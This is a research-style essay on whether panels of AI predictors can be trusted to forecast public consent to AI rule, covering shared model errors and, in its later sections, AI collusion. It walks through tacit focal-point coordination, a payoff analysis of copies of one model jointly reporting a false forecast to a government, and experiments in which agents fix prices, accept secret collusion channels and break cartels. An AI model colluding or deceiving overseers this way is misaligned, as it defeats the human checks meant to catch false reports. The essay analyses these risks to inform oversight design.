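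The larger weights tended to go to models with unusual errors rather than to the most accurate models. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. The weighted forecast did much better than the plain average overall, but it barely beat always forecasting 50%, and it was closer to the outcome than the average on only 46 of the 94 questions. The weighting also requires a record of similar questions with known outcomes, which nobody has for proposals to hand lawmaking to an AI.

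No voting rule can help when every model is wrong. Chen found that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. This is a real example of the earlier point that pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Because 17 problems is a small number, the plausible range is wide, from 3% to 8%. The models wrote their own answers, so they may not all have given the same wrong one.

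When the models disagree, it is hard to know which to believe. On the harder test, the best of Chen's 15 models was right 85% of the time, and at least one of the 15 was right 97% of the time. Chen tried several programs for choosing which model to trust on the easier tests, but they produced almost none of the possible gain. A varied panel did beat repeated answers from a single model of similar quality.

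Majority votes often lose to the best individual model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. Models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with using several copies of each one, but none of 4,928 mixtures beat the most accurate model.

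Comparing panels with the best model is a little unfair, since people can identify that model only if they already have the answers. With no record of votes on similar proposals, a government would have to pick its one predictor almost blindly, so it should compare the panel with a typical member instead. Nearly all of Fortuna and Bertalanič's mixtures did better than a typical member.

### Why do they share mistakes?

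The main suspected causes of shared mistakes are the training text, the developer, the architecture and post-training on human feedback. To separate their effects, someone would have to train models that differ in only one of these, such as two models that are alike except that their training texts don't overlap. None of these researchers did this.

Comparisons of existing models can't isolate the cause of shared errors, because companies differ in many ways at once. Kim and colleagues find that models from the same company share more errors, but the cause could be the company's data, its feedback training or something else. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) finds that four models from competing companies make similar errors about the world's writing systems, and attributes these errors to the text they all learn from. That is plausible, but similar feedback training could have the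 same effect.

There are a few hints about why AI models make similar mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models with post-training to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes. From the same analysis, they concluded that switching to Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, may not be enough to make models more diverse. Spiro reports that the topics on which the models were too optimistic resembled those on which human forecasters had been too optimistic before ChatGPT, as one would expect if the models had picked up the bias from human writing. But that correlation is based on five topics, and it disappeared in later questions.

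Researchers have tried changing how they question the models, which is much cheaper than training new ones. When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and made the judges' answers more random, the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Gorbett and colleagues fitted the probes for each pair of models on separate halves of the data, in case the shared examples were producing shared errors. This lowered the correlation by about 0.04 for one type of probe and had no effect on the other.

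The format of a test can also create patterns that look like shared ignorance. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. This preference stayed with the letters when Ali reordered the options, and it came mostly from one very small model.

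The experiments make the wording of the question an unlikely cause of the shared mistakes, at least for Kohli's judges, but all four suspected causes remain possible. A government therefore can't choose an independent panel just by reading about how each predictor was built. It would have to test the candidates together on questions with known answers, preferably about what people accept.

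## Do models err together about what people will accept?

Most of the evidence so far on whether models err together comes from questions about facts. To predict consent, a model has to be right about what people think. Language models might be good at this, since they learned from what people write, but the people who write the most aren't typical of the public.

### The 2024 American election

During the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers asked a range of AI models almost every day how voters would answer exit-poll questions. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, compared the predictions about Kamala Harris with five polls, by Ipsos, ABC News, Quinnipiac, Gallup and CNN. They had usable answers from nine configurations, each a model with or without internet access.

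All nine models overstated the share of people with a favourable opinion of Harris. Their median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polling average. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80%, although polls showed that opinion of her was split about evenly. This is very close to the imagined case of five predictors that report 60% when true support is 45%.

Internet access didn't consistently help. The connected versions changed their predictions more often but kept the same bias. Giving predictors access to the news may therefore not correct an error they share.

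The models did not consistently overestimate every politician's popularity. Their predictions for Donald Trump were within about 10 points of one another, and were too high for three of the polls and too low for the other two. Parikh and colleagues suggest that this difference between Trump and Harris arose because the models had a decade of text about Trump as a candidate, whereas Harris had entered the race only months earlier.

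The study has some weaknesses. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so they are several generations old. There are also fewer than nine distinct models, because some were counted twice, once with internet access and once without. Three other models gave no usable figures for Harris, often because they refused to predict, which may have left the more overconfident ones in the sample. The models were also predicting what voters would say after the election, while the polls had asked adults, registered voters or likely voters before it, but that difference is unlikely to explain predictions above 80%.

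### Six newer models on eight policy questions

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested six models, including two versions of GPT-6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1. Each model played 640 personas, which were fictional South Koreans with ages, jobs and life stories, and chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys. The models' totals differed from the real survey results by 23 to 31 percentage points on average.

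The study doesn't report how strongly the models' errors correlate, but its published results allow a rough estimate. On five of the eight questions, all six models erred in the same direction. If each model were equally likely to err in either direction, independently of the others, this would happen on about one question in 32. The correlation between two models' errors averages about 0.67, which makes the six models equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Averaging all six reduces the typical error from about 27 points to 21, whereas if their errors were independent, it would fall to about 11.

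The largest shared error was about help for families. In the real survey, 56% of respondents preferred tax benefits to cash payments. The six models put that figure between 2% and 11%, so a unanimous panel would have been wrong about which policy the majority wanted.

Eight questions are very few, and their format may have caused some of the shared errors. The models chose between two positions, while the people in the surveys had picked from longer lists. When Jang and colleagues gave one of the GPT-6 models the original questionnaire, its average error barely changed, but it erred in the opposite direction on three of the seven comparable questions. The error about tax benefits remained. The models also answered as if they were citizens, rather than forecasting what citizens would say.

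Apart from this calculation, the case for correlated error about people rests on models erring in the same direction. All three models in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) gave socially desirable answers more often than real respondents did. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured which way models leaned between opposing opinions and found that most pairs of models had similar leanings, especially if they came from the same family. These similar leanings could produce shared errors if a model's own opinions affect its estimates of other people's.

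Models don't always err in the same direction. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared people's and models' judgements of short descriptions in experiments that varied details such as whether a worker has children. For some details, including children and sexual orientation, different models were biased in different directions. A government therefore can't assume that a panel of models will lean towards accepting a proposal, or that its members will lean the same way.

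### Simulated groups that agree too easily

A claimant might say that people would accept its rule after discussing it properly, and offer a simulated discussion as evidence. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested how well AI agents reproduce real group discussions. People in 100 groups had tried to solve a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao created one agent for each participant, gave it that person's answer from before the discussion, and let the agents talk.

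The agents reached full agreement far more often than the people. About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, and an old answer from a silent member could count as disagreement, so the raw gap is misleading. Among the 45 human groups where everyone spoke, 51% reached full consensus, compared with 85% of the matching AI groups in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode, gaps of 34 and 44 points. A separate comparison using only submitted answers gave almost the same gaps.

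Agreement among the agents was a poor sign that they were right. When Shao disguised the puzzle so the agents could not rely on a memorized solution, groups in reasoning mode agreed 99% of the time, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Both modes used the same DeepSeek model, though a Qwen model also agreed more than people did in the raw comparison. A logic puzzle has a correct answer that can lead everyone to agree, unlike a question about who should draft the laws. In a small test based on 20 people in Japan discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents held to their positions more than the people did. So simulated agreement can be too high or too low, probably depending on the topic.

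Jang and colleagues ran a test on a political question with a known result. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll, in which citizens study an issue and discuss it before giving their final answers, on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers had each model play 498 of the original respondents, using details such as their age, occupation and party. These are the percentages in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

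| | Before any information | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57 | 59 |
| Six models, range | 29 to 89 | 31 to 49 |
| Six models, average | 55 | 41 |

Before the discussion, the models' predictions varied widely, but their errors largely cancelled and their average was 2 points off. Afterwards their predictions were much closer together, and all six wrongly predicted that a majority would support halting construction. An observer who took their growing agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted them more, even though their average had become less accurate.

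The agents reached similar positions even when they could see only their own earlier comments, so they hadn't simply talked one another into it. The models also knew the result, since all six correctly recalled the real panel's recommendation when asked directly. This is only one poll, and the good average at the start may have been luck.

Overstating consensus is a more serious error in a claim of consent than in most forecasts. A company choosing between two designs only needs to know which one more people prefer. But if an AI says that people consent to its rule, a minority who would refuse still matters, because the AI would rule them too. A simulation that put opposition at 5% when it was really 40% would get the majority right but make a divided public look almost unanimous.

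The error would be even worse under coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts where people's better-informed wishes agree. A simulation that produced false agreement would let the AI act on questions where real people, however well informed, would remain divided. If all five predictors relied on simulations like this, a government would see near-unanimity both within each simulated public and among the predictors, and might count it as two separate reasons for confidence.

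### Asking for the percentages directly

Simulated publics lack variety partly because a model playing one person at a time tends to repeat the same answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 78% of the time. They also gave it each combination of persona and survey question 50 times, and for 57% of the combinations it gave the same answer every time. Real people who fit one description would disagree with each other, and this method loses most of that disagreement.

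*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) found the same lack of variety in policy choices in Chile, France and Brazil. Models also exaggerate the differences between groups and understate the differences within them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that Americans' political leanings explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in models' simulated answers.

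Models predict survey results much better when asked what percentage of people would choose each answer than when asked to play individual respondents. On 100 questions from American surveys, Jang, Kim and Lee found that 46% of the answers would have to move to a different option to match the real results when the model played individuals, compared with 22% when it estimated the percentages directly. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods on 84 policy questions for 20 groups of Americans. The direct estimate was closer to the real answers in 77% of the 1,680 cases.

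This is good news for the panel in the example, because its predictors estimate a percentage and don't have to imitate anyone. But an error of 22% is still large when the threshold is 50% and the forecast is 60%. Direct estimates can also share a bias. The models that overstated Harris's popularity were estimating percentages directly.

The loss of variety is also one of the few shared flaws that researchers have traced to a particular stage of training. Jang, Kim and Lee compared three families of open models before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. They asked each model to produce answers in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B. The error was about 20% in all three families before this training and between 34% and 54% after it. More training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect. Since nearly all developers train their models to follow instructions,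 rival models can develop this flaw without sharing any data.

### Evidence in the models' favour

Models have also learned some surprising things about how people think, including about consent. Arbel (2025) repeated an experiment by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers in *The Generative Reasonable Person*. A customer buys a product only to earn reward points and plans to give it to charity. In one version, the shop assistant lies about what the product is. In the other, the assistant describes it truthfully but lies about the points.

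People said that the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they also judged that the customer had consented more in that case. If consent depended on how much a lie matters, one would expect the opposite. Seven of eight models, all from different developers, reproduced this strange pattern in their judgements of consent. They may have seen discussions of Sommers's 2020 article in training, but the result is still impressive because standard legal doctrine would have led them to the opposite judgement.

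The models were much worse at judging how much consent there was. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated consent at 3.7 on average when the lie was about the product and 4.7 when it was about the points. The models' averages were 2.1 and 2.4, and all eight gave lower ratings than people did. Arbel speculates that post-training makes models cautious about consent. This shared error would work against a claimant, but it concerns whether someone has consented. A model could underestimate that and still overestimate how many people would say yes.

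The outcome of a vote with a threshold depends on the level of support. A panel could correctly predict that people would prefer AI-drafted traffic rules to AI-drafted criminal law and still be wrong about whether a majority would accept either.

Training models on people's actual choices helps them predict preferences. The Brazilian models described in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* predicted which of two proposals a person would prefer with 65% to 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even when both proposals came from the same candidate's programme and knowing the person's favourite candidate didn't help.

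Newer models are not clearly better at imitating respondents. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 47 language models on a survey of Lithuanian employees, giving each model the profiles of 100 real people. The best model only matched a simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers. The newest release did worse than an earlier one in five of ten product lines, and clearly better in none. The models answered with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and the questions were about work, not politics, so newer models may have improved in ways this test couldn't detect.

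### How well do people predict people?

Human pollsters make shared errors too. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) examined 4,221 polls from the last three weeks before 608 American state elections. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the published margins of error implied. Polls of the same election also tended to miss in the same direction, by about 2 points on average. Pollsters struggle to reach the same groups of people and use similar rules to guess who will vote.

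Averaging more polls can't remove this shared error, but the error is far smaller than the 10 to 15 points by which the typical model overstated Harris's popularity. Pollsters ask people what they think, so their errors come mainly from whom they reach and how they ask. A predictor also has to work out the answers, which is another source of error.

Relatives who make medical decisions for incapacitated patients do something closer to predicting consent. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies that asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined situations and asked their relatives or other representatives to guess the patients' answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time. Representatives whom the patients had chosen did no better, and neither did those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand.

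People who know a patient well are wrong about the patient's choice a third of the time, but the total for a large group is often easier to predict than one person's choice. Suppose 45% of voters would accept AI-drafted laws, and a relative of each voter guesses that voter's answer with 68% accuracy, whether the true answer is yes or no. The guesses would then add up to about 48% support. Errors like these pull the total towards 50% but can't push it past 50%. The guesses could turn 45% into 60% only if they were wrong more often in one direction than the other.

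Relatives could share such a bias as well. However, each one judges a different person and has private knowledge of that person, so many of their mistakes cancel in the total. Five AI predictors all judge the same public from much the same text, so fewer of their mistakes cancel.

### Why a new form of rule is harder to predict

Models predict familiar political opinions best. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tested three models on questions from a Taiwanese election survey without giving them any example answers to those questions. They were right 52% of the time overall, compared with 58% for statistical models trained on the same population. Their accuracy was 67% on partisan attitudes but 23% on personal judgements. People don't yet divide along settled party lines over whether to accept rule by an AI, so 67% is probably too high an estimate of how accurately models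 would predict their views on it.

For a familiar question, people can also measure a predictor's bias and correct it. If a model has overstated support for similar referendums by 10 points, they can subtract 10 from its next forecast. Nobody has voted on rule by a superintelligence, so people can't measure a model's bias on that question. Jang, Kim and Lee acknowledge that even for ordinary surveys, nobody can verify a model's estimate for a new population in advance without real answers from that population.

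There may also be no settled opinion to predict. Most people have never had to decide whether an AI should draft their laws. Someone might say yes when thinking of clearer tax forms, then no after learning that parliament could not take the power back. Support could also depend on who explains the proposal, what the AI does during the campaign and whether an unrelated AI accident happens the week before. A predictor would have to forecast those things too. Even a correct forecast of the vote might be little help in predicting what people would accept after a year under the new system.

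When there is little direct evidence, predictors have to rely more on the text they share. Almost everything people have written about being ruled by machines is fiction, argument or speculation, and the writers might be much more enthusiastic or much more frightened than the public.

Even a wide spread of forecasts wouldn't rule out a shared bias. The models in Parikh and colleagues' study disagreed much more about Harris than about Trump, yet all their forecasts for Harris were too high.

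## Would rival predictors collude?

Collusion differs from the shared mistakes of honest predictors. The colluders in the earlier example know that only 45% of people would accept AI-drafted laws, but they report 60% because each would gain if the proposal passed. To succeed, they must settle on a false figure, and each must expect enough of the others to report it.

Rival predictors could message each other to agree on the figure they will give. Messages would also let them promise favours or threaten any predictor that breaks the deal, but anyone who can read the messages will have evidence of the collusion. Tacit coordination needs no messages, so it leaves no such evidence, and keeping the predictors apart doesn't prevent it.

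"Collusion" normally suggests guilty intent, which is hard to establish in an AI system. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the word for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying that the agents have human-like understanding or intent. The experiments described here likewise show what AI systems did, but provide only limited evidence about why.

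### How can they coordinate without messages?

Suppose two people in separate rooms each have to name a number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if the numbers match. If they chose at random, they would win 1% of the time. People do much better than that, because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100 and expect others to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling called these obvious choices focal points.

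Copies of a language model can do well at this game without any attempt to coordinate. When Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o for a random number, it answered 42 so often that two copies answering separately would both give 42 about 61% of the time.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured the chance that two randomly chosen players would give the same answer. In the main comparison, seven open-weight models matched one another more often than people did when the instruction was simply to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Telling the models to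 choose the most culturally relevant answer raised their match rate to the human level or above.

Models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups. More reasoning didn't improve coordination. One model often wrote an elaborate justification and then used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in a list the researchers had shuffled. So similarity may matter more than intelligence for this kind of coordination, at least in current models.

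The five predictors would have an easier task than the players in these games. If the claimant has announced that 60% of people would accept its proposal, that figure is an obvious focal point. Their reports don't need to match exactly, since 57% and 62% are both above the threshold. The tests show that models can coordinate on an answer, but not that they would do so to deceive a government, because no test required a model to report something it believed to be false.

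### A game with two copies of one model

Suppose the company behind the proposal supplies two copies of one model as predictors. Both copies estimate support at 45%, but the company wants them to report 60%. If both report 60%, the government adopts the proposal without a vote, and each copy gets 5 points of whatever its training has led it to pursue. If both report 45%, each gets 1 point for an accurate forecast. If they disagree, the government takes a poll to find the actual level of support. The honest copy then gets 3 points and the other loses 2.

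These are the points for one copy:

| | Other copy reports 45% | Other copy reports 60% |
|---|---|---|
| This copy reports 45% | 1 | 3 |
| This copy reports 60% | −2 | 5 |

A copy that expects the other to be honest should be honest too, since 1 is better than −2. A copy that expects the other to report 60% should do the same, since 5 is better than 3. Game theorists call both outcomes equilibria, because neither copy could gain by changing its report alone.

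Let p be the chance that the other copy reports 60%. The expected points are:

reporting 60%: 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2

reporting 45%: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1

Reporting 60% is better when p, the probability that the other copy also reports 60%, is above 0.6. Two strangers might never become that confident in each other. But both copies run the same model with the same instructions, so if one leans towards reporting 60%, it has good evidence that the other does too. Both can therefore report 60% without communicating.

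Now suppose the government raises the reward for exposing a false report from 3 points to 6. Each copy then earns more points by being honest, whatever the other does: 6 instead of 5 if the other reports falsely, and 1 instead of −2 if the other is honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and standard game theory predicts that both copies will report 45%, even though both would do better if both reported 60%.

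But a copy could instead conclude that the other copy will make the same choice it does, so the only realistic outcomes are that both report 60% and get 5 points, or both report 45% and get 1. It would then report 60%. Whether a model reasons like this depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose when others' choices are linked to its own. This is one reason a larger reward for honesty may not be enough to separate copies of the same model.

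### Petrol prices in Germany

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to their margins, the gap between price and cost.

The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four signs changed sharply within four weeks: how often it changed prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. About a fifth of stations met this test. Adopters might differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins, so the researchers used adoption across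 each station's brand to estimate the software's own effect.

Adopting the software raised margins by about 15%. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, whereas better demand prediction alone should also have raised them at stations without any. In areas with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when all of them had adopted than when none had, and didn't rise when only some had.

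Adopters also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. If rivals match every cut immediately, a station wins few customers by cutting its price and has less reason to do so. This could keep prices high without any agreement.

The developers say their software is designed to raise profits and most customers let it run without human intervention. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand behaved anticompetitively. They also don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same program. If they did, a single supplier may have been coordinating prices, much as one company might if it had built several of the five predictors.

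### Do language models collude on prices?

Researchers can observe much more in a simulated market. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model that set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds, without exchanging messages. Each unit cost $1. With full competition, the price would be about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.93. The researchers measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the firms obtained:

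profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means the firms earned no more than they would under full competition, and a score of 1 means they earned as much as a monopolist. The results depended on the instructions:

| Instruction | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit and collude | $1.78 | 0.61 |
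| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |

The first row best shows what the models do unprompted. The copies obtained 44% of the possible gain, even though the instructions didn't mention collusion and the copies started near the competitive price.

The paper argues that collusion persists even when people forbid it, but the third row is weak evidence for this. The profit gain in that row has a margin of error of ±0.28, so the true value could be zero. The copies raised prices so far that they lost customers, and the researchers describe this behaviour as less rational. Buyers still paid more than before. A GPT-5.4 model responded better to instructions not to collude.

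Even the high prices in the first row might not come from collusion. Two copies that both tend to overprice would also earn more than competitive firms, even if neither responded to the other. There is some sign of this tendency, because when the researchers removed the business language and presented the task as an abstract mathematical problem, the copies chose an average price of $2.83, far more than even a monopolist should charge. As with the panel, a shared error can look just like collusion from the outside.

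The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make its pricing more or less competitive, which moved the profit gain between 0.01 and 0.78. Seven AI models then rated the model's written reasoning for signs of collusion, but their ratings didn't reliably follow the change in behaviour.

### An offer to collude

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether models would accept help with colluding. They placed agents in two four-player games and offered them either a private channel to one other player or private strategic hints. They told the agents that this help was secret and unfair to the other players, and the agents could refuse it without penalty.

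Ten of the 12 models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But someone who wanted predictors to collude would have no reason to describe the plan as unfair. When the researchers described the same channel as private and exclusive, without calling it unfair, Claude accepted it every time and Qwen accepted it 58% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted neutrally worded offers.

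The instructions explain some of this behaviour. The agents had been told to survive and score as many points as possible. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, but still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the hints 24% of the time and the channel 68% of the time. The eight open-weight models behaved as before. When the offer no longer seemed to come from the game's designer, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only 52% of the time, so some agents may also have been deferring to whoever ran the game.

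When the offer included ethical concerns about using the tool, none of the larger models accepted more than 16% of the time, while three of the four small models still accepted more than half the time. So more capable models don't necessarily collude more readily, at least when someone points out the problem.

Many alliances never formed, because the chosen partner also had to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time, but in 97% of cases it chose Claude, which refused, so only 3% of its offers led to an alliance. But it could easily have chosen a more willing partner, so a single honest player doesn't always prevent collusion.

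Zeng and Rudzicz then observed four small models using these tools. One game was a bluffing card game in which each player can challenge the previous player's claim. Once two players had a private channel, their challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their scores roughly tripled to 32 points per game. In 74% of the messages, the agents made or confirmed promises not to challenge each other. The agents came up with these promises themselves, but the strategic hints included an explicit instruction to protect their partner.

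This experiment resembles a panel meant to check a claimant more closely than the others do. Predictors that agreed never to question one another's forecasts could protect a false forecast in the same way. However, the models were small and the game rewarded deception, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a predictor would lie to a government.

### Agreements that fall apart

The company Andon Labs has tested stronger models by having them run competing vending machines in a simulation. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five contests in which Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

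A later contest shows how easily these deals can break down. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models all paid $1.50 for a drink, and Sol proposed that nobody sell one for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 for a chance to take their customers (Reece, 2026). Over the whole contest, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

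TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that each model was told to make more money than the others. The models chose to fix prices without being told to, but the instruction gave them a reason to betray each other, because a model that kept its word might come second. Their cartels might have been more stable if they had been told to maximise the group's total profit, or even just their own.

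A predictor that agreed to report 60% could break the agreement by reporting 45%, but it would gain only if someone rewarded it for being right. If the government cancels the vote, people may never find out which report was correct. Without a reward for accuracy, an agreement to report a false forecast might be more stable than an agreement to fix prices.

These systems set prices or played games, and none forecast public opinion. Their behavior shows that some current models will coordinate against other people's interests when the models benefit, and that whether they do depends heavily on their instructions and choice of partner. The field of AI control studies how people can safely get useful work from AI systems that might be working against them, alone or together.

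### Conditions that help or disrupt collusion

Evidence from today's models may not carry over to superintelligent predictors, so the debate about those relies on arguments. Many AI-safety researchers have assumed that several superintelligent systems would collude and act as one. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disagrees. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he restates an argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can arrange systems so that collusion is a losing strategy, even for selfish ones. He lists six pairs of conditions:

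| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Collusion works even if some don't join | Collusion fails unless everyone joins |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Limited communication |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that are hard to see |
| Shared knowledge of all this | No shared knowledge of what matters strategically |

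The effect of adding predictors depends on how many a plot needs to succeed. Suppose each predictor independently has an 80% chance of joining. If the plot needs all of them, it succeeds 33% of the time with five predictors but only about 1% of the time with 20. If it needs only a majority, it succeeds 94% of the time with five and more than 99% of the time with 20. A larger panel therefore helps only if a few honest reports can stop the plot. They can't if the reports are averaged, because four colluding predictors who report 60% and one honest predictor who reports 45% still produce an average of 57%.

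This calculation assumes that the predictors decide independently, but copies of one model don't. If all 20 are copies that always make the same choice, the chance that all of them join stays at 80%. Predictors from rival companies should be less predictable to one another, but their mistakes, as noted earlier, are often almost as similar as those of models from the same company. Giving the predictors different roles might help more. Drexler wants some systems to propose answers and others to look for faults in them, but all five predictors in the example have the same job.

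Cutting off communication would stop the predictors from bargaining or making threats. It would do much less to stop them from coordinating on a focal point, because each predictor can already infer the others' likely answers from the claimant's public announcement of 60%.

Repeated forecasts can help sustain collusion because they allow retaliation. A predictor that is honest this month may lose the others' cooperation next month, much as a petrol station that cuts its price may find that rivals soon match it. Asking for a single forecast avoids this, as does using fixed models that keep no memory of earlier rounds, which Drexler considers natural anyway because it gives consistent results. But a government monitoring public support would probably ask every few months, and the companies behind the predictors would remember earlier rounds even if the models didn't.

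The government could also hide how many predictors it is asking and what it will do with their answers. But it can't ask whether people would accept rule by an AI without revealing what is at stake. A clever predictor could probably guess that other AI systems are answering the same question. Drexler replies that the predictor would also have to expect critics and judges unlike itself, which would make a joint lie risky.

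Drexler's argument assumes that developers can build superintelligent systems for particular tasks and control the information that reaches them. He allows that some of these systems may have bad goals and want to deceive people. He also thinks intelligence doesn't have to come as a single entity with goals of its own, so some predictors might have nothing to gain from a proposal to collude.

### Would superintelligent predictors find a way?

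Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, rejected this argument in a written exchange with Drexler. He thinks it is arrogant to expect that people can stop 20 systems from cooperating if the systems are much smarter than their overseers and would all do better by cooperating. The systems might find a strategy that the designers of the safeguards didn't anticipate.

His argument only requires that the predictors have something to gain together, which he thinks is true unless their goals are almost exactly opposed. Suppose the job of drafting the laws is worth 100 points to whichever of the five predictors gets it, and each has an equal chance if the proposal passes. Each then expects 20 points if it passes and nothing if it fails. They are rivals for the job, but all five benefit from telling the government that people would accept the proposal. In a zero-sum contest, they would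 have nothing to gain as a group.

Another participant in the exchange objected that AI systems with different goals have no more reason to side with one another than with people, and that any system that partly shared human values might prefer to work with humans. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligent systems could predict one another's reasoning well enough to know who would keep a bargain, but people couldn't, so they couldn't join the deal. If people could read an AI's intentions that well, he argued, they could negotiate with one AI and wouldn't need a panel.

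This argument is strong for systems that have goals in the wider world, plan for the long term and understand one another very well, but weaker for systems that lack any of these features. Yudkowsky accepted that developers could get relatively weak AI systems not to cooperate, but he questioned what people would do with them before stronger ones arrived. The panel has the same problem, because predictors too weak to collude may also be too weak to catch a superintelligent claimant's mistakes.

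Drexler answered that showing how some systems could collude doesn't show that all of them would. He claimed only that some arrangements can resist collusion, so dismissing the whole approach would require something close to a proof that every arrangement fails. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody is likely to produce such a proof, and that some possible group of 20 superintelligences would contain a defector.

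Drexler is right about the logic, but a government has to know that its own panel is safe, not just that a safe arrangement exists. When a mistake could put an AI in charge of drafting the laws, the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to rely on the panel.

### Does collusion depend on how developers train the predictors?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano takes both sides of this question seriously in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). He imagines two agents that can each try to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 point. If the other agent interferes, it gets the point and the thief loses 2. Each agent always gains by stopping the other, which might suggest that no cookie will ever disappear.

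But if the agents can commit to a policy of "I will stop you only if you stop me", both can steal freely. If the designer rules out commitments, the threat of later retaliation has the same effect. If the agents meet only once, they might still collude by communicating, reading each other's reasoning or simulating each other. Christiano doesn't know whether there are other loopholes, and Yudkowsky has a similar worry about Drexler's conditions.

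Even so, Christiano wasn't convinced that collusion is a fatal problem, because the common training methods he examined don't seem to reward it. Suppose a developer trains a predictor on thousands of past surveys, adjusting it after each forecast to come closer to the real result. If it exaggerated support to help another predictor, it would do worse on that question, and training would push it back towards accuracy even if the other predictor would later have helped it in return. In an idealised form of this training, the system provably does about as well over many rounds as any fixed alternative would have done on the same questions.

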